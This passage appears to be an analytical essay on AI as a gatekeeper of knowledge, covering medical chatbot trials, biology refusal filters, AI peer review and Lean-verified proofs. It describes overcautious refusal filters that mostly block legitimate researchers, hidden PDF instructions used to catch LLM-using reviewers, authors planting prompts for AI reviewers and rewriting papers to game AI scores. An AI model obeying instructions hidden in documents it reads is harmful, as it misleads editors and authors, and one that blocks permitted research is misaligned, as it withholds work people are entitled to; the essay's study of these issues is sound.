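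People accepted wrong answers too readily in the film experiments, but often failed to use right ones in the Oxford trial. One likely reason is that the film advice was a single short answer, while the medical chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average and left users to choose. Only 34% of these suggestions were correct, and users' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. People who can't judge answers for themselves may do badly whether they get one confident answer or several tentative ones.

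Emanuel and Baker-Butler fairly object that participants were describing someone else's symptoms. Real patients can answer questions about how they feel, though they may be frightened or in pain. A better chatbot could also ask for the missing facts instead of waiting for the user to mention them.

### Results with newer models

The Oxford trial ran between August and October 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which are well behind current models. Nobody appears to have repeated it with human users and newer models. A larger Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration* (2025), enrolled 6,360 people to compare an LLM with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results appear to be unpublished.

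Researchers have tested newer models without human users, and disagree about what the results mean. In a 2026 study cited by *CARE-Bench*, OpenAI's health service, ChatGPT Health, underestimated how urgently patients needed care in 51.6% of emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame much of this on the test, which required the AI to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. When they tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own, the models were right 63.6% of the time in a similar exam format, and 70.1% of the time when they could reply freely to messages written as a patient might write them.

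The format mattered most in an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Across all cases, though, the models still misjudged about three in ten of the patient-style messages. Two of the five tested models graded these free-text replies, so they may have missed errors they shared. The researchers also wrote the messages themselves and allowed only one per case. The study suggests that the ChatGPT Health figures understated models' knowledge, but it doesn't test whether real people would give the models enough information or follow their advice.

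### People who have no doctor to ask

Many people don't have a good doctor available. A chatbot with a 30% error rate looks dangerous next to one, but for these people the relevant comparison is with searching the web, asking a relative or doing nothing. A chatbot is free or cheap, works at night and will explain a diagnosis as often as the patient likes. In the Oxford trial, chatbots were no better or worse than people's usual methods for deciding where to get care.

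AI can also make a visit to the doctor more useful. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hospital in Sichuan, China, added a chatbot to its online appointment system. Before the visit, the chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and gave them general medical information. The researchers expected patients to explain their problems more clearly and request fewer unnecessary treatments. They also thought better-informed patients might have more authority in the consultation, which would matter most to those who feel unable to question a doctor.

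Patients sometimes use AI to catch a doctor's mistake. Bean and colleagues note that stories of successful self-diagnosis are now common, and cite a news report that ChatGPT found the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed. A patient who asks an AI after seeing a doctor gets a second opinion, which can be fairly independent if she describes her symptoms without repeating the diagnosis.

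There are also stories of harm. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital, with a bromide level more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. Neither kind of story shows how often AI helps or harms, because people who get an adequate answer from a chatbot rarely make the news. The patient-safety organisation ECRI nevertheless named medical use of chatbots the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

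Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth was concerned about what they left out. Readers can look up a false statement, but they are unlikely to look for a warning they don't know is missing.

### What AI companies withhold on purpose

Some omissions from AI answers are deliberate. Companies decide which questions their models should refuse, train the models to follow those rules, and may add filters that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Biology is a difficult case because some of the knowledge that helps researchers develop a vaccine can also help someone make a disease more dangerous.

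Companies base these decisions partly on tests of how much a model could help someone with little expertise, but the results are sometimes inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against helping people make biological and similar weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it hadn't established that it was.

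Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people, because so few users want to make a weapon. Suppose 100 out of every million biology questions come from people who intend harm, and a filter blocks 95% of those questions and 1% of the others. It would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the questions it blocked would be legitimate. This could still be worthwhile if one of the 95 might have led to an epidemic. But the filter mainly hinders people who study dangerous diseases, including those who work on treatments and vaccines, and a low refusal rate across all users can hide how often it blocks these researchers.

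Refusals also stop some people more than others. A trained virologist, including one who wants to cause harm, can usually find the same information in journals or ask a colleague, though it takes longer. Refusals therefore protect best against people who lack the skill to manage without AI, and they are hardest to justify when the information is already easy to find.

A researcher who thinks a refusal is mistaken can rephrase the question, try another company's model or ask for special access. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has allowed for giving trusted users a less restricted version. Such access is easier to get for a scientist at a well-known university than for one at a small laboratory the company has never heard of. The company also judges complaints about its own rules. An outside panel of biologists could review a sample of refusals in confidence and report how many were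 unnecessary, which would give researchers some protection without publishing the dangerous answers.

### Central control or open contest

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on misinformation, argues against giving AI systems central control over which opinions are too misleading for people to read. This is a different kind of decision from refusing to explain how to make a weapon. According to the paper, developers can't tell whether such a system is reliable without already knowing which claims are misinformation, and they can't know that without a reliable way of identifying them. Supporters of central control can point out that AI assesses far more material than people could, so it may do more good than harm overall even if it often errs in difficult cases. But its developers would still have to know that it identifies misinformation reliably.

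The problem is less circular in medicine than the paper suggests. A trial can show whether a drug works, and a biopsy can show whether a growth is cancerous, regardless of the AI's answer. Developers can use such results to test a system before trusting it on similar questions. The objection is stronger for political disputes, where people disagree about which evidence would settle them.

Developers could instead have AI follow expert consensus. According to the paper, a consensus may leave out the experts who disagree, or reflect a practical compromise between people who still have doubts. Scientists also change their minds, and the claims least likely to change, such as that the Sun is a star, are seldom the ones people argue about. These are good reasons not to delete whatever contradicts a consensus, but weaker reasons for a layperson to ignore the consensus, since she usually has no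 better guide.

The alternative comes from the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who defended free speech as a way of finding the truth. If an unpopular minority is right, open debate gives it a chance to persuade everyone else. If it is wrong, the majority learns better reasons for what it already believes. According to the paper, though, debate can fail in both cases. Opponents of vaccination may persuade people who were right to trust vaccines, and a mistaken majority may only get better at defending its mistake. The philosopher Ben Saunders even argues on Mill's grounds that governments may temporarily censor vaccine misinformation in a pandemic, because the conditions that debate needs to work are missing then.

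The paper proposes relying on journalists, podcasters, civil society groups and other human intermediaries who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another. They may also know how to make that knowledge credible to a particular audience, which researchers often don't. AI would be one more intermediary. This avoids giving a single authority the final say, but people can also check one another badly, as when ten newspapers repeat the same press release and provide no more independent evidence than one would.

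Mill's argument also doesn't apply well to dangerous biology. Open debate can expose a false claim about a vaccine, but it can't make a pathogen recipe harmless, because the recipe is dangerous when it is correct. This is a reason to withhold such recipes while leaving people free to argue about vaccine safety, the origins of a disease or the refusal rules themselves.

A system that most people consult first for ordinary questions has more influence than other intermediaries, even if it censors nothing. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) raises the concern that people find it harder to revise their beliefs when technology keeps other relevant voices from reaching them. A chatbot could counter this by naming those who dispute an answer and explaining why they do. Repeating the film experiments with two conflicting AI answers could test whether that would help, by showing whether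 people become willing again to say that they don't know.

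## Should AI systems judge which research is published?

When a chatbot answers a medical question, it draws partly on research that other gatekeepers have already approved, mostly through peer review. Referees describe a manuscript's strengths and faults and usually recommend whether to publish it. The editor, or at a conference a senior researcher called an area chair, then weighs their reports and makes or recommends the decision.

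Referees advise authors on how to improve a paper and help decide whether other scientists will take it seriously. The decision affects careers as well as knowledge, especially in AI research, where conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. An AI system could give good advice without being fit to make the decision, and most of the evidence so far is about advice.

### More papers than referees can read

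AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. It needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them, nearly three times as many as in 2025 (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Early-career researchers do much of this work, almost always unpaid (Verma, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026).

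AI has also made papers harder to sort. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that a polished manuscript used to signal months of effort, and that referees took clear prose as evidence of clear thinking. Anyone can now produce such prose on demand, so Kostakos wants referees to ignore most of the writing. That would make their job harder, because they could no longer dismiss a careless paper after a page.

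The growth has also reached arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the papers but don't referee them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

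The limit applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with three good papers has to hold one back, while someone with two worthless ones can post both. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, and notes that even rejected submissions count towards the limit. But referees' time has always restricted what journals publish, and most researchers can post a third paper the following month.

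ICML, another large AI conference, has a rule aimed at people who split one piece of work into many papers. Authors who submit several papers on related topics have to cite and discuss each one in the others, or ICML may reject them. The rule targets this practice more directly than a monthly limit does, but someone still has to read the papers to enforce it.

### Reviews that AI wrote without permission

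Some overworked referees have let AI write their reviews. Emi (2025) estimated in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that AI had written 15,899 of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a third large AI conference. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement. ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve their writing, but having AI write the whole review could violate the conference's code of ethics.

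Pangram sells software that detects AI text, so it benefits from finding a lot of AI text. But when the company ran its detector on reviews from 2022, the detector didn't classify any human-written review as fully AI-generated. False alarms therefore probably explain little of the 21%. The test doesn't show how many AI-written reviews the detector misses.

The conference's organizers have not confirmed the figure. ICLR (2026) reports that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, but it doesn't give the number. Area chairs could treat a flag as one sign of a poor review. ICLR had earlier warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they posted false claims or invented references.

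Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as edit the prose. Another possibility is that reviewers in a hurry both use AI and give generous scores, since a harsh score needs more justification.

ICML's organizers have published their own figures. In 2026, the conference's Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs, while Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organizers checked for violations. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that an LLM would read but a person wouldn't see. It told the LLM to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely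 unlikely to use both by chance.

This trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The penalty probably deters others, but it also meant that any co-authors had their papers rejected for a reason unrelated to the research.

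The trap worked only on reviewers who gave the PDF to an LLM and copied out the answer, but many more broke the rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers. In it, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under Policy B admitted at least one forbidden use. The true rates could be higher or lower, because rule-breakers may have been less or more willing than others to answer.

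ICML had also assigned some reviewers to one of the two policies at random. The policy made almost no difference to scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under Policy B were 5.5% to 7% longer. This comparison tested the rules, and it is only weak evidence about the effects of using LLMs, because many reviewers under the ban used them anyway and those under Policy B didn't have to.

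### The AAAI trial

In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Every paper had at least two human reviews in the first round.

The system converted each PDF to text and gave an LLM both versions. The LLM examined the paper five times, for its overall argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It combined its findings into a draft, criticized the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the results. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes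 earlier tests on papers with deliberate mathematical errors and on papers with text designed to manipulate the system.

All the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. In each response, the participant rated one review, human or AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

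AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (0.22). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

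Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews were poor at judging how new or important the work was.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to respond. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejecting their paper, and they had less reason to resent an AI system that made no recommendation. This may help explain why authors favoured AI more strongly than committee members did. It can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted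 also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

A survey of preferences can't show whether the criticisms were right or whether they led the committee to accept better papers. An author may find detailed suggestions helpful even if they miss the flaw that makes her result wrong. The laypeople who rated bad medical answers highly made a similar mistake, though researchers are much better able to check claims about their own work.

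Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that an LLM had introduced into published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for an LLM given a single instruction to review the paper. It found 76% of the errors about correctness but only 45% of those about significance. The test didn't count false alarms, and another LLM decided whether a review had identified the error. AI-made errors may be easier for AI to find than scientists' errors.

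### How good the criticisms are

Experts have since checked AI criticisms one at a time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI systems. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

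GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated of up to three human reviewers per paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Twenty-six percent of their criticisms concerned issues that no human had raised.

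Some features of the study favoured AI. Kim and colleagues limited the AI systems to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made 8.8 on average and might have scored higher if they had to pick their best five. The AI systems also followed a format that required quotations as evidence. All 82 papers had been published, so the study can't show whether AI would have kept bad papers out.

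The AI systems had 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans didn't share. The systems often didn't know the accepted methods of a subfield. A specialist would know, for example, that her field accepts a sample size that looks too small to an outsider. The systems also often lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or treated small problems as serious.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviewers. It compares Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by carefully chosen experts, whom a Harvard service paid to comment on the drafts before they were submitted to journals. Claude's reviews were better on every criterion and invented no sources. Relative to their length or number of claims, they contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the experts'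 reviews.

GPT-5.5, an AI model from a different company, did most of the judging, though former journal editors also compared a sample of the reviews and preferred the AI's. King and Worthington guarded against one kind of bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. The service also tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can advise authors, but little evidence about whether AI should decide what to publish.

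Good advice can also take a lot of time to follow. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted a median of 36 concerns in each GPT review and 11 in each human one. Requests for extra experiments or analyses were more common in the AI reviews, while human reviewers more often wanted a clearer explanation. An author can rewrite a paragraph in an hour, but an extra experiment may take months. An area chair also has to decide which of the 36 concerns matter.

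### Where AI and human verdicts differ

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared AI scores with the decisions on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which usually go to the papers it rates most highly. Three models scored each paper without knowing the decision. The median scores out of 10 were:

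| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers** | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. Gemini's scores were so high that its typical score for a rejected paper matched the other models' typical score for an accepted one. A conference that switched to Gemini from one of the others without changing its threshold could therefore accept many more papers.

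The human reviewers had two advantages in this comparison. The conference used their scores to make its decisions, so the scores and decisions were bound to agree to some extent. Each human figure also averages several reviewers' scores, which allows finer distinctions than a single AI score. The study shows that AI judgements differ from the conference's, but it can't show which were better.

### Reviews that resemble one another

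*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that any automated reviewer should meet. It must preserve the variety of opinion among experts, and authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science. The paper argues that current systems fail both conditions.

To test how varied the reviews were, the researchers converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and wording, then measured how close these lists were. Among the real ICLR reviews, those that Pangram labelled as fully AI-written were about 4% more similar to one another across papers than the rest were. The difference was larger when the researchers had AI systems review 60 papers. AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar than human reviews of it. Across different papers, GPT-5.1's reviews were 37.4%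 more similar than human reviews, and Claude's were 17.6% more similar.

The human reviews came from many people, and one person's reviews of different papers would probably also resemble one another. The comparison is still relevant because a conference that relied on one model would replace many reviewers with one. The similarity grew when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it.

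Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they compared reviewers' criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human reviewer, even if each AI review is better than each human one.

### Raising a score without improving the science

Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper and an AI review of it, and told the LLM to rewrite the paper. This "paper laundering", as they call it, took one instruction, cost about 25 cents and included no new experiments. When they tried it on 60 papers with different instructions and models, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

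The rewritten papers contained more hedges, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Some also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so a less honest paper could score higher. The papers also became more similar to one another.

A rise of 0.45 points would change the outcome only for papers near the threshold, but a large conference has thousands of those. The experiment measured AI reviewers' scores, so it doesn't show that people are harder to fool. If Kostakos is right that referees have long rewarded good prose, the rewriting might have impressed them too. But writing that pleases one human referee may annoy another, while the same rewriting raised scores from several models.

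Some authors have tried a cruder trick, hiding instructions in their papers for an AI reviewer to praise the work. This exploits the same weakness that ICML used to catch its reviewers. Conferences forbid this and can search for hidden text. Laundering is harder to prohibit because most conferences allow authors to improve their writing with AI.

### Whether AI would judge better than people

The best argument for AI reviewers is that human decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. Human review was therefore more consistent than random selection, but whether many papers were accepted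 still depended on which committee reviewed them.

An AI system could be far more consistent than human referees, but it could make the same mistake every time. Baumann and colleagues argue that different referees' errors partly cancel out, whereas errors that AI systems share do not. Authors can also try another journal if they think a referee was unfair. If every journal used the same model, they might all wrongly reject the same paper, and scientists might stop attempting the kinds of work the model scored badly.

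Human referees are more accountable than AI systems, but mainly to editors. Most referees are anonymous, so authors can't hold them to account. Editors know who they are, can ask them to explain a criticism and can stop inviting those who do the job badly. When an AI system writes the review, the editor has to answer for it herself, and she may not know the subject well enough. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, adds that checking whether an AI review is any good can take as much work as reviewing the paper.

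AI is easier to justify as a gatekeeper when people can check its objections quickly, which they can do for some criticisms but not for judgements about importance. An editor can confirm within minutes that a cited paper doesn't exist, for example. ICLR used software to look for invented references in its 2026 submissions. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people examined any flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

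Speed matters most to authors, and they can get it without giving AI any power over publication. In January 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. The tool commented on about 4,500 papers, typically within half an hour, and the referees never saw the comments. But the more authors use such tools before submitting, the less an AI review will add later, because they will already have dealt with most of the problems it would find.

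### What conferences and journals allow

Some venues ban AI reviewing. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, NeurIPS made reviewers promise not to write reviews with AI, because the submissions are confidential. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that the publisher Elsevier lets referees use AI to improve a report they have written themselves, but that they should not share the manuscript with it. Such rules protect unpublished work and independent judgement, but they depend on reviewers' honesty. ICML's experience suggests that many reviewers will break a ban they agreed to, and that organizers will catch only the careless ones.

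Other venues allow some AI use if reviewers disclose it. ICLR did this and held reviewers responsible for everything they posted. PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, expects people to write the reviews and declare any help from AI. Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that some reviewers don't declare this help, while others declare it properly but publish several reviews very quickly. Readers can learn from a disclosure that AI was involved, but not whether the reviewer read the paper.

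Referees who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated, because they can't assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. They acknowledge that AI prose is imperfect evidence that this judgement is missing. The rule could hurt scientists who did careful research but used AI to write it up because they don't write English well.

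AAAI's approach, in which AI provides an additional review and people decide, does the least harm if the AI is wrong. But the human reviews are independent of the AI's only if the reviewers form their own views first. Few committee members said the AI review had changed their minds, but people can be influenced without noticing, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment were. A conference could avoid this by hiding the AI review until the human reviewers have submitted theirs.

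EMNLP, a conference on language technology, went further in 2026 by planning to show AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviewers. The AI reviews then have no influence on the decision, so they can't stop the committee from accepting a paper with a serious error. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received these comments revised their reviews.

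NeurIPS has been testing AI assistance for reviewers in a randomized trial. Some reviewers work alone, some can use an LLM freely, and others use one in a structured way. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. This should be better evidence than a survey in which everyone knows which reviews came from AI, but it still measures opinions of reviews. To find out whether AI improves decisions, a conference could add manuscripts with known serious errors to its submissions and compare how many each group's reviews lead the committee to accept. It would also need to count the sound papers each group rejects. Some of the test papers should be rewritten by an LLM to please AI reviewers, since authors will do the same once those reviews affect decisions.

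## Can science rest on AI results that people have not checked?

Referees rarely repeat an experiment or rerun the calculations behind a paper. They assume the authors used accepted methods and could explain each step. This assumption is doubtful when part of a result comes from an AI system whose workings nobody can follow.

### Koskinen's argument from trust

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from Hardwig's observation that scientists depend on work they can't check. Most philosophers who study this dependence think trust makes it reasonable. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements trusts her not to invent data or cut corners, and to make acceptable value judgments, such as how many false alarms to tolerate. Training, peer review and written records support this trust. But this kind of trust makes sense only when the person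 trusted can be held accountable for what she does.

Ordinary instruments fit this account. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but somebody does, and in relying on the microscope she trusts that person. Koskinen argues that with machine learning there is no such person to trust. She uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is essentially opaque to a person if that person, by nature, cannot know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. The biologist could study optics, but nobody, including the developers, can trace everything that happens inside a large neural network. So no person can take informed responsibility for the network, and it can't take responsibility for itself.

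Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch of swirling colours. In 2018, researchers found that image classifiers would label almost any scene containing this patch a toaster. A scientist would notice if her software mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she might miss a subtler error.

Koskinen considers treating the scientist and the AI system as a single "extended" agent, much as a person's notebook might count as part of her memory. She doubts this works because nobody can fully explain an opaque AI system, whereas a scientist who uses a familiar instrument without thinking can still stop and explain it, or ask its maker to.

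The argument covers only AI that scientists use to justify their claims. Koskinen agrees that a system's opacity does no harm if the system suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test that hypothesis by ordinary means.

### Replies to Koskinen

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents are liable for the damage their three-year-old does, although they can't trace what happened in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, test and monitor a system so that it works reliably, and warns that Koskinen's standard would give AI companies an excuse to deny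 responsibility for their products.

The example of the parents is weak. Their liability means that someone will pay for a broken window, but it gives the neighbours no reason to believe what the child says. The comparison with scientists' minds is better, but Koskinen answered it in 2024, in a passage that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. She expects someone to be able to explain the criteria behind each classification, though she doesn't ask researchers to describe their brains.

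Peters replies that developers can support an AI system's answers much as human experts support their own. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to deposits in the brain and cite her training and record. Explanation tools can highlight the features that an AI system relied on, and developers can test the explanation by masking those features to see whether the answer changes. Peters also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based research somewhat less than other research without rejecting it.

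Highlighting the features an AI system relied on gives scientists a reason to agree with it if they already recognise those features as evidence. Radiologists, for example, know what deposits in the brain mean, whoever points them out. If the system relies on a pattern that nobody has linked to the disease, highlighting it shows them which part of the image the system used but gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

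In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that AI poses no new problem, using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nobody understands everything it learned in training, yet scientists have good reason to rely on it. Ortmann thinks they need evidence that the system is reliable for the task, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly. People then remain accountable for the tests, but not for the system's inner workings.

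Ortmann's reply is convincing for AlphaFold2 because researchers can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured, but this doesn't settle whether the untested predictions count as knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that they do, and gives up the idea that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The philosopher Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but argues that the basis for that reliance is philosophically new.

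A system's record still doesn't show that its next output is right. The doctor with an opaque cancer prediction had the same problem. In mathematics, people can avoid it by checking each result, however the AI found it.

### What a proof checker verifies

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean.

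Lean lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A fairly small program, the kernel, tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. If one necessary step is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds.

The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous conjecture, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then easy, because every such number is the sum of two odd numbers. Lean will accept the proof because it is valid, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture.

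Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret such proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Buzzard's four questions:

- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

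The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.

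The last question was a concern because Lean had had such a bug before. Several people therefore ran the proof through other checkers, some written independently in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations, the units of a Lean proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

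People have more to check when an AI system has written the statement as well as the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard noted a month later that nobody had yet tested many of them systematically. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check whether the translated statements match the originals.

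OpenAI has had to retract three of its papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean verification before they publish. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, for example, held back a result on the equations of fluid flow because its verification hadn't finished.

Koskinen's worry hardly applies here. Nobody can trace how Claude found the proof, but nobody needs to, because the proof is public and anyone with enough computing power can check it. Mathematicians still have to trust the people who wrote the definitions and the proof-checking software. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that answers are fragile when people can't survey the steps behind them, so somebody very skilled has to check them. With a Lean proof, a skilled person still has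 to check the statement being proved, but software can check the steps.

### Sciences that have no proof checker

A proof checker could confirm that the formulas in a drug trial are correct. Someone would still have to observe whether the patients took their tablets, whether the nurses recorded the right doses, and whether the drug works as well in older people, because a proof checker can't confirm facts about the world.

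Checking can also take much longer than producing the result. An AI system can predict in seconds whether a patient's cancer will return within ten years, but checking the prediction takes ten years. AI may suggest far more drugs than laboratories can test. If scientists let another AI system choose which ones to test, no one will ever check most of its rejections.

Researchers in these fields therefore combine several imperfect checks, such as a second laboratory, a different method or another reader. Combining checks helps less if they tend to fail together.

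### Three checkers and one source

Suppose three checkers each judge correctly 90% of the time, and scientists accept the majority's verdict. If the checkers' errors are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in another 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three repeat the same source, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

Now suppose that each checker, separately, follows the source half the time and otherwise judges alone. In half the cases, at least two checkers follow the source, so its answer wins the vote and is right 90% of the time. In the other half, at most one follows it, so the three opinions are independent and the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

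| | Majority right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| **Each follows one source half the time** | 93.6% | 1.7% |
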